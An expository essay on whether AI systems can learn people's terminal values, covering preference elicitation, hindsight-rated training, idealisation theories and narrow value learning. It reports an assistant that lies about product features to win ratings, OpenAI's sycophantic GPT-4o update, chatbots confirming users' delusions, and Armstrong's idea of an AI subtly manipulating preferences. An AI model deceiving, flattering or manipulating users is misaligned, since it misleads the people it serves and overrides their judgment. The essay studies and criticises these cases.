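Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to identify ends themselves. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for a proper conversation. Only the second criterion reflects what they care about in the friendship.

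In their study, 500 Americans considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in her situation. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, or ask about a time when they had acted on the value. It was also supposed to check that each thing they named mattered to them in itself. It then wrote a "values card" that the person could edit. For example, one card about honesty might describe watching for doubts about one's own claims, and another might describe noticing when one's words feel false.

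The next stage combined these cards into a "moral graph". GPT-4 wrote stories about people moving from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph got an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. A ranking procedure first developed for web pages then picked out the winning values, giving more weight to a value if it had beaten others that ranked highly.

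About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, and 89 per cent felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that a value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part, though nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts. These results are encouraging if the aim is an agreement that people will accept, but they are weaker evidence that the cards describe what people ultimately want. People in the choice blindness research often accepted reversed moral statements as their own, and people would probably be even readier to accept a thoughtful, flattering card that a machine had written from their own words.

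Many participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. GPT-4 may have helped them find values they already held or form new ones, and both would feel much the same to them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a convincing story from the model could sway people's judgments of what is wiser. To find out whether the cards were accurate, someone would have to follow the participants and see whether they attended to what was on their cards when they next faced a hard choice.

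### Asking again afterwards

All of these methods ask people to judge something before they know how it will turn out. The alternative is to ask them afterward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots trained on two kinds of ratings, those users give at the end of a conversation and those given after the outcome is known.

An immediate rating includes V, the term in the bootstrapped return for the person's own estimate of what will follow. A shopping assistant can raise that estimate by being helpful or by saying that a television has a feature it lacks. If its training rewards high immediate ratings, it rewards both. A later rating comes after the person has taken the television home and can see the picture for themselves, so the assistant gains nothing by inflating their hopes.

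Training a chatbot this way on real purchases would be slow and could hurt people, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They also had a second language model give the training ratings in place of people. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the real usefulness of the advice fell. Training on ratings that accounted for the simulated outcomes improved both.

They then tested the finished chatbots on 200 real people, with half using each version. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned the chatbot before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot straight away, and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. The usefulness score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product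 divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,200 when $900 would have been enough scored 0.75.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people could not tell which chatbot had served them better. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings, at least when the chatbot knows things the user doesn't.

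The experiment is less informative about ends because Liang and colleagues gave participants theirs, so nobody had to work out whether they really wanted 8K resolution. In hindsight, participants learned that a means had failed, just as the brother might if a doctor corrected his belief about penicillin.

Hindsight does sometimes seem to teach people what they ultimately want, but it can take decades. Greenberg imagines someone who goes into finance because he associates having little money with having little freedom, and realizes after thirty years of hard work that he has given up his freedom. A simulation good enough to warn him at twenty-two would have to predict most of his working life. Even a real rating at the end of those years would be hard to interpret, because people adapt to what happens to them. A man who reports being satisfied at fifty-two may have got what he wanted or got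 used to something else.

### The party host's mistake

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, even while still reaching into it. A host who only watches will probably refill the bowl.

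The researchers think that websites make the same mistake when they treat time spent on the site as a sign of satisfaction. They model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. While the reflective side is interested, each item (a post or a video, say) is worth v to it, and the time could have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, it is still interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user leaves only when the impulsive side fails to want another. That side wants another with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". The averages for a visit are:

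items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that the user is glad to see, and the second part covers the rest. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will stand | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
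| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last two rows, the visits are equally long, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth twice as much as at first. A company trying to please users by lengthening their visits could not tell from the length alone which result it had achieved. If it made the content any more moreish than in the third row, the user would expect to waste the evening and stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some people abruptly delete their accounts after using a site heavily.

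The researchers don't conclude that all impulsive use is bad. People also go back for more salad, and in some versions of the model, making content more moreish also makes it more valuable, up to a point. The researchers count the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

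*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting responses such as replying or lingering for two minutes or more. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked each person, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

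Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But when asked to rate tweets, people scored the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets overall, and scored its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated lower than a random recent one about 55 per cent of the time.

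The political tweets the algorithm selected were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the tweets it selected made people feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues then made a third set for each user from the ten tweets that user had said they most wanted. These tweets were less angry than the algorithm's choices. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. They contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

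So even when people stop to think, some of what they ask for is one-sided. This may be partly because they had little to choose from, since each set came from only about twenty tweets and the algorithm had picked half of them. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and may have been tired by the twentieth tweet.

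### Why neither is simply true

Whether people's answers or their behaviour better show what they want depends on the case. For the party guest, and probably for many of the users who lingered over angry tweets, answers show what they want and behaviour shows only what they can't resist. But the woman in the string quartet gives better evidence by playing than by talking of keeping her mind sharp. Greenberg doesn't believe people who say that they do fun things "so I don't burn out". He suspects that they are reducing several ends to the one or two that their friends approve of.

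An answer also depends on how the person interprets the question. A user who says she doesn't want more political tweets may mean that they are unpleasant, yet read them anyway to stay informed before she votes. She has then treated the question as one about enjoyment, and hasn't mentioned that reading the tweets is an interim value for her. Another user may say he wants a serious article because he would like to be someone who reads serious articles.

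Even a perfect division between impulse and reflection wouldn't separate means from ends. The guest's impulse is to eat the chip for its taste, which he wants for its own sake. When he reflects, he may want to stop because of his figure, and want a better figure because of what people will think. Even if a machine correctly favored the reflective wish over the impulse, it would be treating a means as an end if it recorded that wish as a terminal value.

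Asking and watching are more useful together. The woman with the flavoured chips said that their strong taste made her eat less. An observer would not easily have guessed this from her shopping, but can now check it. Suppose she actually eats more of them than she would of plain chips, and a friend tells her so. If she switches to plain chips, her ladder was probably right at least as far up as eating less. If she believes her friend but keeps buying the flavoured ones, she may just like the taste.

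The values closer to what she ultimately wants are much harder to check this way. Her friend can count chips, but can't give her self-esteem without the figure she wants and then see whether she still cares about her weight.

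## Can what a person would want if better informed stand in for terminal values?

Even when nobody can test a person's ends directly, one could ask what the person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and treat the answer as what they really want. Philosophers call this idealisation. It allows for people being wrong about their ends without assuming that the right ends exist independently of them, because the standard is still what they themselves would want.

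Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains part of the appeal. If a person's good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be unclear why she should care about it.

### The smoker who thinks smoking is harmless

The method works best on mistakes about means, such as that of the smoker in de Font-Reaulx's example, who would quit if he knew the risk. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to him and a serious illness is worth −200. He thinks smoking raises his chance of the illness by one percentage point, when it really raises it by 30:

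- What he believes: 10 − (0.01 × 200) = 8
- With the true risk: 10 − (0.3 × 200) = −50

As with the brother's penicillin, correcting the belief changes only the interim part of the sum, here from −2 to −60.

A machine could in principle do this for every belief a person has. A reader's comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, describes the steps. The machine models how the person decides, separates their ends from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. The result would show that someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wants water. Separating ends from beliefs is the difficult step, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's ends from the other causes of their behaviour.

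Correcting ends is harder, even with that step complete. If the smoker knows the risk and would still rather have the pleasure than the extra years, no further fact about cigarettes shows that he is wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists eight people who seem to be mistaken about what to value, and thinks only one of them, Alfred, is making a straightforward mistake about means. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and would give it away if he pictured those lives vividly.

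Unlike Alfred, who needs one fact, Denny already has the facts. Anyone who says he really wants to give the money away is therefore assuming that the vivid picture is a better guide than his present state of mind.

### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt accepted that assumption and built a test on it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person goes over the relevant facts repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Nobody may use praise, authority or rewards to influence the result. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process.

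Brandt applied the test to things people want for their own sake as well as to means. He thought some desires of the first kind would fade because they rest on false beliefs, attitudes absorbed from parents, a single untypical experience, or early deprivation. A miser who grew up hungry might stop caring about his bank balance after reminding himself often enough that he will never be hungry again. If he still cared, the desire would count as rational under Brandt's test.

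David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) that the same facts can be presented in different ways, and that the presentation can affect what a person wants. Denny might respond to photographs of the children but not to a table of death rates. Brandt requires the facts to be vivid, but this does not determine which photographs Denny should see, or whether he should also hear a recording of the piano.

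Another problem with informed desires is that a fully informed version of a person is in a different position from her and needs different things. Muehlhauser and his co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would do well to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and so has no desire to look them up.

Peter Railton's solution, in *Moral Realism* (1986), was to make the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors in reasoning. The informed cinema-goer doesn't need to look up the film times but would want her ordinary self to do so. In Railton's own example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. The informed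 Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

This handles the difference in position well. However, Lonnie already wants to feel better, so his adviser mostly corrects his choice of means. Railton's definition also covers ends, but for those the adviser has no measurement to check the advice against.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used a similar idea for a different purpose. He wanted a way to tell a very powerful AI what to do without writing a list of moral principles that might be wrong. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. A friend would still have to choose how to help, and could tell Fred where the diamond is, quietly move it into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time.

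Yudkowsky then extends the idea to questions that Fred has never thought about. He proposes that the AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Each condition does a different job:

- **Knowing more** leads Fred to box B.
- **Thinking faster** would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would see a simpler way after another week's thought.
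- **Being more the people we wished we were** can remove an end. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. If his hatred faded he would be horrified by his earlier wish, so Yudkowsky leaves it out.
- **Growing up together** means that the AI predicts how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them reflecting alone in a padded cell.

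The plan is "coherent" because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips but perhaps not on the best pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky also names three ways in which one person's extrapolated wishes can be unreliable. *Spread* means that the prediction could come out several ways. *Muddle* means that the person would contradict themselves, such as by refusing a banana if they had one and complaining if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The greater the distance, the less willing the AI should be to act on a positive instruction, though it should still listen to warnings. For example, if our distant future selves would probably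 prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Later in the document, he doubts whether this rule belongs in the AI's first instructions, whose main purpose is to find out what kind of system people would want to replace it.

### Adding up what a person already cares about

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda relies less on imagining a wiser person. It is a plan for combining someone's existing preferences into a single utility function, the scores a decision-maker tries to maximize. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring.

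Armstrong begins with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, or walking home safely rather than being mugged. He looks for them in a person's mental models because he has proved that behaviour cannot reveal preferences. He acknowledges that treating these as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. The AI would find more of them by asking, or imagining asking, short hypothetical questions that don't push the person into an unusual state of mind. It would then estimate how strong each preference is, extend it to new situations and add the results together.

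People also have preferences about their preferences, and these adjust the weights. Suppose that for Joe in the cafeteria, pleasure in sweets counts 5 for the cake, while health counts 3 and looks count 1 for the fruit. The cake scores higher, 5 to 4. If Joe's wish for more self-control cuts the weight of pleasure to 3, the fruit scores higher, 4 to 3. But Joe also thinks that people can be too rigid, and if that raises the weight of pleasure to 4.5, the cake scores higher again.

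The method can separate means from ends, at least in easy cases. If a man wants to date someone because he expects it to make him happy and respected, Armstrong would record happiness and respect as what he wants. The AI would steer him away if he was wrong about what the relationship would bring. As with the smoker, this correction is right only if he didn't want anything from the relationship for its own sake.

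Armstrong aims for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one. He hopes that different ways of combining the preferences would all avoid disaster, partly because "don't kill everyone" would be one of the preferences being combined. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the plan to a simple imaginary agent and found that there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

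### Lives that someone has to live

An adviser who recommends one life over another has to know what both are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. As Muehlhauser and his co-author explain the argument, some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias.

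Suppose a young woman is choosing between joining a silent religious order and becoming a touring musician. Her adviser could read every book about convents and still not know what the silence would be like for her. If the adviser toured first and then entered the convent, she would experience the silence as a former musician, while the young woman would enter without having toured.

The adviser could try to avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, then recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering the convent alongside twenty years of concerts may be so unlike living there that the adviser misjudges it, and that recovering so many lives at once might drive her mad. Requiring the adviser to stay sane may not help, because perhaps anyone who stayed sane through this would be too unlike the young woman to speak for her.

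Muehlhauser and his co-author reply that no single mind has to make the comparison. A machine could simulate many versions of the woman, each living one life, and have them vote and bargain like a parliament, so nobody would have to forget anything. But each version may misjudge the lives it hasn't lived, and the result depends on which versions are included. If nine tenths of the simulated lives involve touring, the musicians will probably win. The two writers accept that these problems might rule out the parliament as a definition of what is good for someone, but they think a method for guiding an AI can tolerate errors, provided that the resulting world is still a good place to live.

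The parliament can also combine advisers from different times of life, who may disagree, a difficulty Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. It is less help with his final objection, that an adviser used to a perfect existence might see an ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Railton could answer that his adviser should consider how that life feels to someone who has never known anything better. That is a fair description of the adviser's task, but Sobel doubts that she could carry it out.

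### Advice from a stranger

Connie Rosati raised a different worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). The informed self may know everything about a person's life and still not care about the same things. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. But an informed self with empathy will want to spare the friends' feelings, and the woman herself may not.

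The abilities that make the adviser well informed can also change what she cares about. She might acquire worse traits as well as better ones, since full information doesn't necessarily make people kinder.

The adviser could reply that tact will help the woman keep her friends. That works if she wants to keep them, but it corrects only her means. For advice about ends, Rosati suggested in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) that the person's ordinary outlook should help determine which conditions count. On this view, what someone would care about under some set of conditions matters only if she would accept, when thinking calmly as herself, that those conditions give her a reason. This ties the advice more closely to her own outlook, but someone who distrusts all reflection can learn little from it.

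Yudkowsky's measure of distance is a more flexible version of the same idea. Between friends, he says, the matter is settled when Fred replies, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." He allows an AI to go further because it could predict people much better than a friend can. Armstrong suggests that an AI might even be right to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards its synthesis, if the synthesis was fairly safe, because people may reject anything a machine tells them about what they want. One reader asked why the AI should not let people object and change the result. Letting them object seems better, because a person's objection may be the only sign that the synthesis has left something out.

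### Two summers in either order

Even a trustworthy adviser might have turned out differently if she had learned the same things in another order. For example, Ines, who is twenty, values being close to her family and being free to go where she likes at 5 points each. She could spend one summer on her cousins' farm, where she would see how good family life can be, and another travelling alone.

Suppose that each summer she sees one of the two ends. If she cares about that end at least as much as the other, the summer adds 4 points to how much she cares about it. If she cares about it less, she pays less attention and the summer adds only 1 point.

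| Order | After the first summer | After the second summer |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, then travel | Closeness 9, freedom 5 | Closeness 9, freedom 6 |
| Travel, then farm | Closeness 5, freedom 9 | Closeness 6, freedom 9 |

Both versions of Ines have had the same experiences and remember all of them, but one moves back to her village and the other doesn't. Repeating the two summers in the same order would only increase the difference between them, and the first version would reach 13 for closeness and 7 for freedom.

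The order in which people receive evidence about facts doesn't matter if they weigh it properly. Suppose Ines thinks there is an even chance that the farm will survive. One report multiplies the odds by 4, and another, given the first, halves them. The odds end at 2 to 1 whichever she reads first. Order does affect her ends, because the first summer changes how the second one affects her.

Perhaps real people are less sensitive to order than Ines and would reach much the same conclusions by any sensible route. Carlsmith treats this as a hope rather than an established fact. He also points out that a person's possible informed selves could disagree about a great deal and still agree on enough to be useful. Hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, for example, and both versions of Ines would refuse a job that kept her away from her family and left her no time of her own.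 Such agreement can help someone avoid terrible mistakes, but it helps Ines less, because she already knew she didn't want that job and was hoping for guidance about the farm.

### Choosing who gets to advise

Somebody also has to decide what counts as being better informed. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or errors in logic, would turn her into an egoist. Whether she really wants to be selfish then depends on whether her better-informed self has read it. She would say afterward that the novel had opened her eyes, but that doesn't settle the question, because people who have been brainwashed say the same.

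One way to choose is to treat full information as better than partial information, whatever anyone thinks of it. That would put the novel on the list. But no human brain could hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being would choose a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors over a world of happy puppies, and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It may have found something wonderful, or its values may have gone wrong. Full information also doesn't resolve conflicts between ends. If knowing some of the facts doesn't settle how Ines should weigh closeness against freedom, it is hard to see why knowing the rest would.

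We could instead use the methods of reflection that the person already trusts. But people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and these might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. Treating those views as final would also put them beyond criticism. And if Fred wants to kill Steve but also wants not to want that, it isn't obvious why the second desire should overrule the first. Armstrong's plan partly addresses this, because a weak preference about one's preferences need not override a strong ordinary one, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

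The remaining option, using whatever method the person would choose after idealisation, is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to settle the matter by voting under the best system. It also isn't enough that the person would endorse the method after going through it. Someone brainwashed by a machine into caring only about paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing, because it had led to more paperclips.

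The best reply is that many useful concepts have vague boundaries. Some men are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs a man must have to count as bald. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously, and accepts that better-informed versions of himself might be worth listening to even if nothing makes one of them the real authority. He treats them as advisers whom a person may choose to follow or ignore, and thinks that people partly create their own values by choosing among them. This is a sensible way to use them, but it means they can't simply stand in for terminal values, because the person already needs some values to make the choice.

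### What changes if a person's ends are fixed

Some of these objections depend on people having no settled ends to discover. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in one part of its program. Anyone could make the robot cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same. If Ines had a fixed set of ends like this, the right idealisation would be the one that matched them. At least one of the two travellers would be wrong about herself. Advisers from different times of her life would agree about her ends, and an adviser who kept those ends would not be the stranger that Rosati worries about.

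The practical difficulty would remain, because nobody can observe Ines's goals directly. A summer on the farm or a persuasive novel could still give her a false idea of what she wants. We would have to find out which kinds of reflection make people more accurate about their ultimate goals, without being able to check their conclusions against those goals.

Sobel's problem of comparing lives applies in either case. Even if the young woman had wanted peace of mind above everything else since childhood, her adviser would still need to know how much of it she would find in the convent. The adviser may be unable to learn that without becoming someone who would find more or less peace there than she would. The adviser who pities ordinary lives could also be mistaken about how well such a life meets the person's fixed ends.

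If ends are not fixed, more accurate reflection won't settle which Ines to believe. Even if both travellers were fully informed and made no mistakes, she would still have to decide where to spend the first summer.

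## Can a system help people without knowing their terminal values?

Suppose Ines decides to start on the farm. An assistant could book her train and find someone to water her plants without knowing whether she cares more about closeness or freedom. Much everyday help, such as a travel agent selling someone a ticket, doesn't require knowing the person's terminal values.

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range of value learning. An *ambitious* value learner learns a person's preferences over long-term outcomes well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might spend years on projects the person would never have chosen, because they lead to what the person ultimately wants. A *narrow* value learner learns the interim goals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment for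 Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors the person would recognise, but it doesn't replace their plans with very different ones.

Christiano sees the theoretical appeal of the ambitious approach but thinks it would be very hard. People give inconsistent answers about how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that "what I want" always refers to a single thing. The machine would also have to extend their preferences to unfamiliar questions, such as which kinds of creatures matter. A narrow learner avoids most of these problems, and people usually notice its mistakes sooner. For example, Ines will find out that week if it books the wrong train.

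A machine can learn interim values on purpose without conflating them with terminal values, as long as it keeps treating them as interim. A narrow learner should make the appointment once and drop it if Ines changes her plans.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the term differently in *What is narrow value learning?*. For him, narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want within some limited domain, whether or not the system represents anyone's goals. The simplest form is imitation, which limits a system to roughly its teacher's level. A system that learns from people's judgments can outperform them, because people can often recognise good work they couldn't do themselves.

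A reader pointed out that a program that only copies someone's behaviour is narrow by Shah's definition but apparently not by Christiano's. Shah replied that the two definitions described the same thing in different ways, since a program that copied the person well enough would have to learn their interim goals anyway.

Shah's and Christiano's distinctions differ more clearly over ends. A program that learns which food Ines likes is very narrow in Shah's sense, though she may want the taste for its own sake. He also allows for a much more general system that works out her life goals and helps her achieve them. His scale measures how many situations a system can handle, whereas Christiano's contrast concerns how far ahead the system looks on her behalf. Only Christiano's version offers a way to help her without knowing her terminal values.

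### How far narrow help might go

Some interim goals are useful for almost any end. Christiano's examples are staying in control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources, and understanding the world and one's own wishes better. A machine could use all its abilities to pursue these goals, and people could decide later what to do with the results. It would need to understand ideas such as "meaningful control" well, but it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed. It would not have to resolve issues on which people's intuitions conflict.

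This is a good argument for keeping options open, but gathering resources always means giving something up. Savings would help Ines whether she ends up in the village or abroad. But if her assistant finds her a well-paid job in a distant city, she will have less time with her family while she saves. The assistant would then have put money ahead of closeness for her before she had decided how much closeness mattered. Money and power are also means that people easily come to want for their own sake.

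Christiano next argues that a machine that can't tell what Ines ultimately wants may still be able to help her think about it, because many errors in thinking defeat a person's immediate aims. If she is comparing two budgets and leaves out the rent, she will want to know, whatever she hopes to do with her life. She could also have more time to think and a wide range of advisers. Christiano suggests that we could eventually define what is valuable as whatever a person would judge valuable after long deliberation of this kind. This definition brings back the difficulties with idealisation, since correcting Ines's arithmetic would not tell her which summer to have first. The proposal is more convincing as a way to help her decide than as a definition of the right decision.

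He also thinks that narrow help could build on itself, which he calls bootstrapping. People with capable assistants can form and carry out much more sophisticated plans than they could alone, including plans for building and supervising better assistants. If the assistants at each stage help people with what they are trying to do at the time, people may never need a machine that understands their ultimate goals.

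Christiano himself worries that narrow value learning may not be enough. A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use them. Such plans would go well beyond correcting errors that someone can easily recognise, so they may require ambitious value learning. He concludes that good narrow value learning would make AI much easier to control, even when it is far more capable than people, but that researchers don't yet understand how the two problems are related.

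### Helping with a mistaken plan

A system that serves people's interim goals faithfully will also serve the mistaken ones. If the man who believes in his useless tonic wants another bottle, the simplest way to help him is to order it. Christiano's allowance for recognisable errors works well here, because the assistant can tell him that the tonic does nothing and let him cancel the order himself.

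The woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer is harder to help. Her assistant can plan her revision, improve her applications and find her a flat near the court. She wouldn't see a mistake in any of these steps today, and good help may get her to an unhappy career sooner. The assistant is no worse in this respect than a good tutor, who doesn't usually ask pupils whether they have picked the right profession, but it might help with nearly everything she does for ten years instead of a single subject.

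False beliefs can also lead a person to leave something they want out of a request. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre, but doesn't think to mention it because they don't know about the metro and assume that any route must cross the river and pass through the centre. An assistant that takes the request literally will send them by metro, and they will miss the centre.

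The proposed system considers the maps the tourist might have in mind and finds the places that every route on such a map passes through. It treats these places as possible unstated goals and includes as many as it can in its plan. If roadworks make it impossible to include the city centre, it asks whether the centre matters. Tulli and colleagues prove that the system needs the fewest questions if it asks first about the places it can't reach by any route, because it can't tell whether an acceptable plan exists until it knows whether those places matter.

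The system doesn't need to know why the tourist wants to see the centre, but it assumes that people answer truthfully and can recognise what they want when someone names it. That assumption is reasonable for a city centre. It is less reasonable for the future lawyer, who would say yes if her assistant asked whether she really wanted to practise law.

### What chatbot companies aim for

Companies that run general-purpose chatbots have to decide how far the chatbots should consider the goals behind a request. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic asks Claude to consider both what a person immediately wants and the final goal behind the request. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices,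 without necessarily fixing them.

A "final goal" in this sense is usually still an interim value. The programmer wants the program to work for some further reason, perhaps to keep a job. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to look one or two steps further along Hume's chain of questions, which is close to what Christiano means by narrow value learning.

More ambitiously, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts that people will rely on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but a student might. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere. Anthropic balances this concern for wellbeing against people's right to make decisions about their own lives, so Claude might mention the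 hours to the future lawyer but should still help with her application.

This is a sensible description of a considerate helper, but it leaves Claude to judge what someone would endorse on reflection. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong post, called Anthropic's plan "wildly optimistic about ambitious value learning". The commenter's main concern was safety, because a refusal to cooperate is a clear sign that something has gone wrong in a system meant only to follow instructions, but is harder to interpret in one with complicated goals of its own. This objection applies more to a system that might resist its developers for the greater good than to one that mentions a second bug.

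### An update that people liked

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of how approval can mislead a developer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called a mistake.

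OpenAI didn't claim that the thumbs ratings alone were responsible, so the episode doesn't isolate their effect. But it fits Liang and colleagues' finding that immediate ratings can mislead. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan wants praise partly for the pleasure of it, and accurate advice as a means to a successful business. An immediate rating can fully reflect the pleasure, but the business may not fail until the following year.

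### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in ordinary use of Claude. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

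A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions, or in which people asked it to judge whether they were good or let it make their personal decisions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped and summarised the results so that nobody had to read private conversations.

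Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

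The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. In 0.018 per cent, people had acted in ways that seemed to contradict their own values. Many of them had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret what they did.

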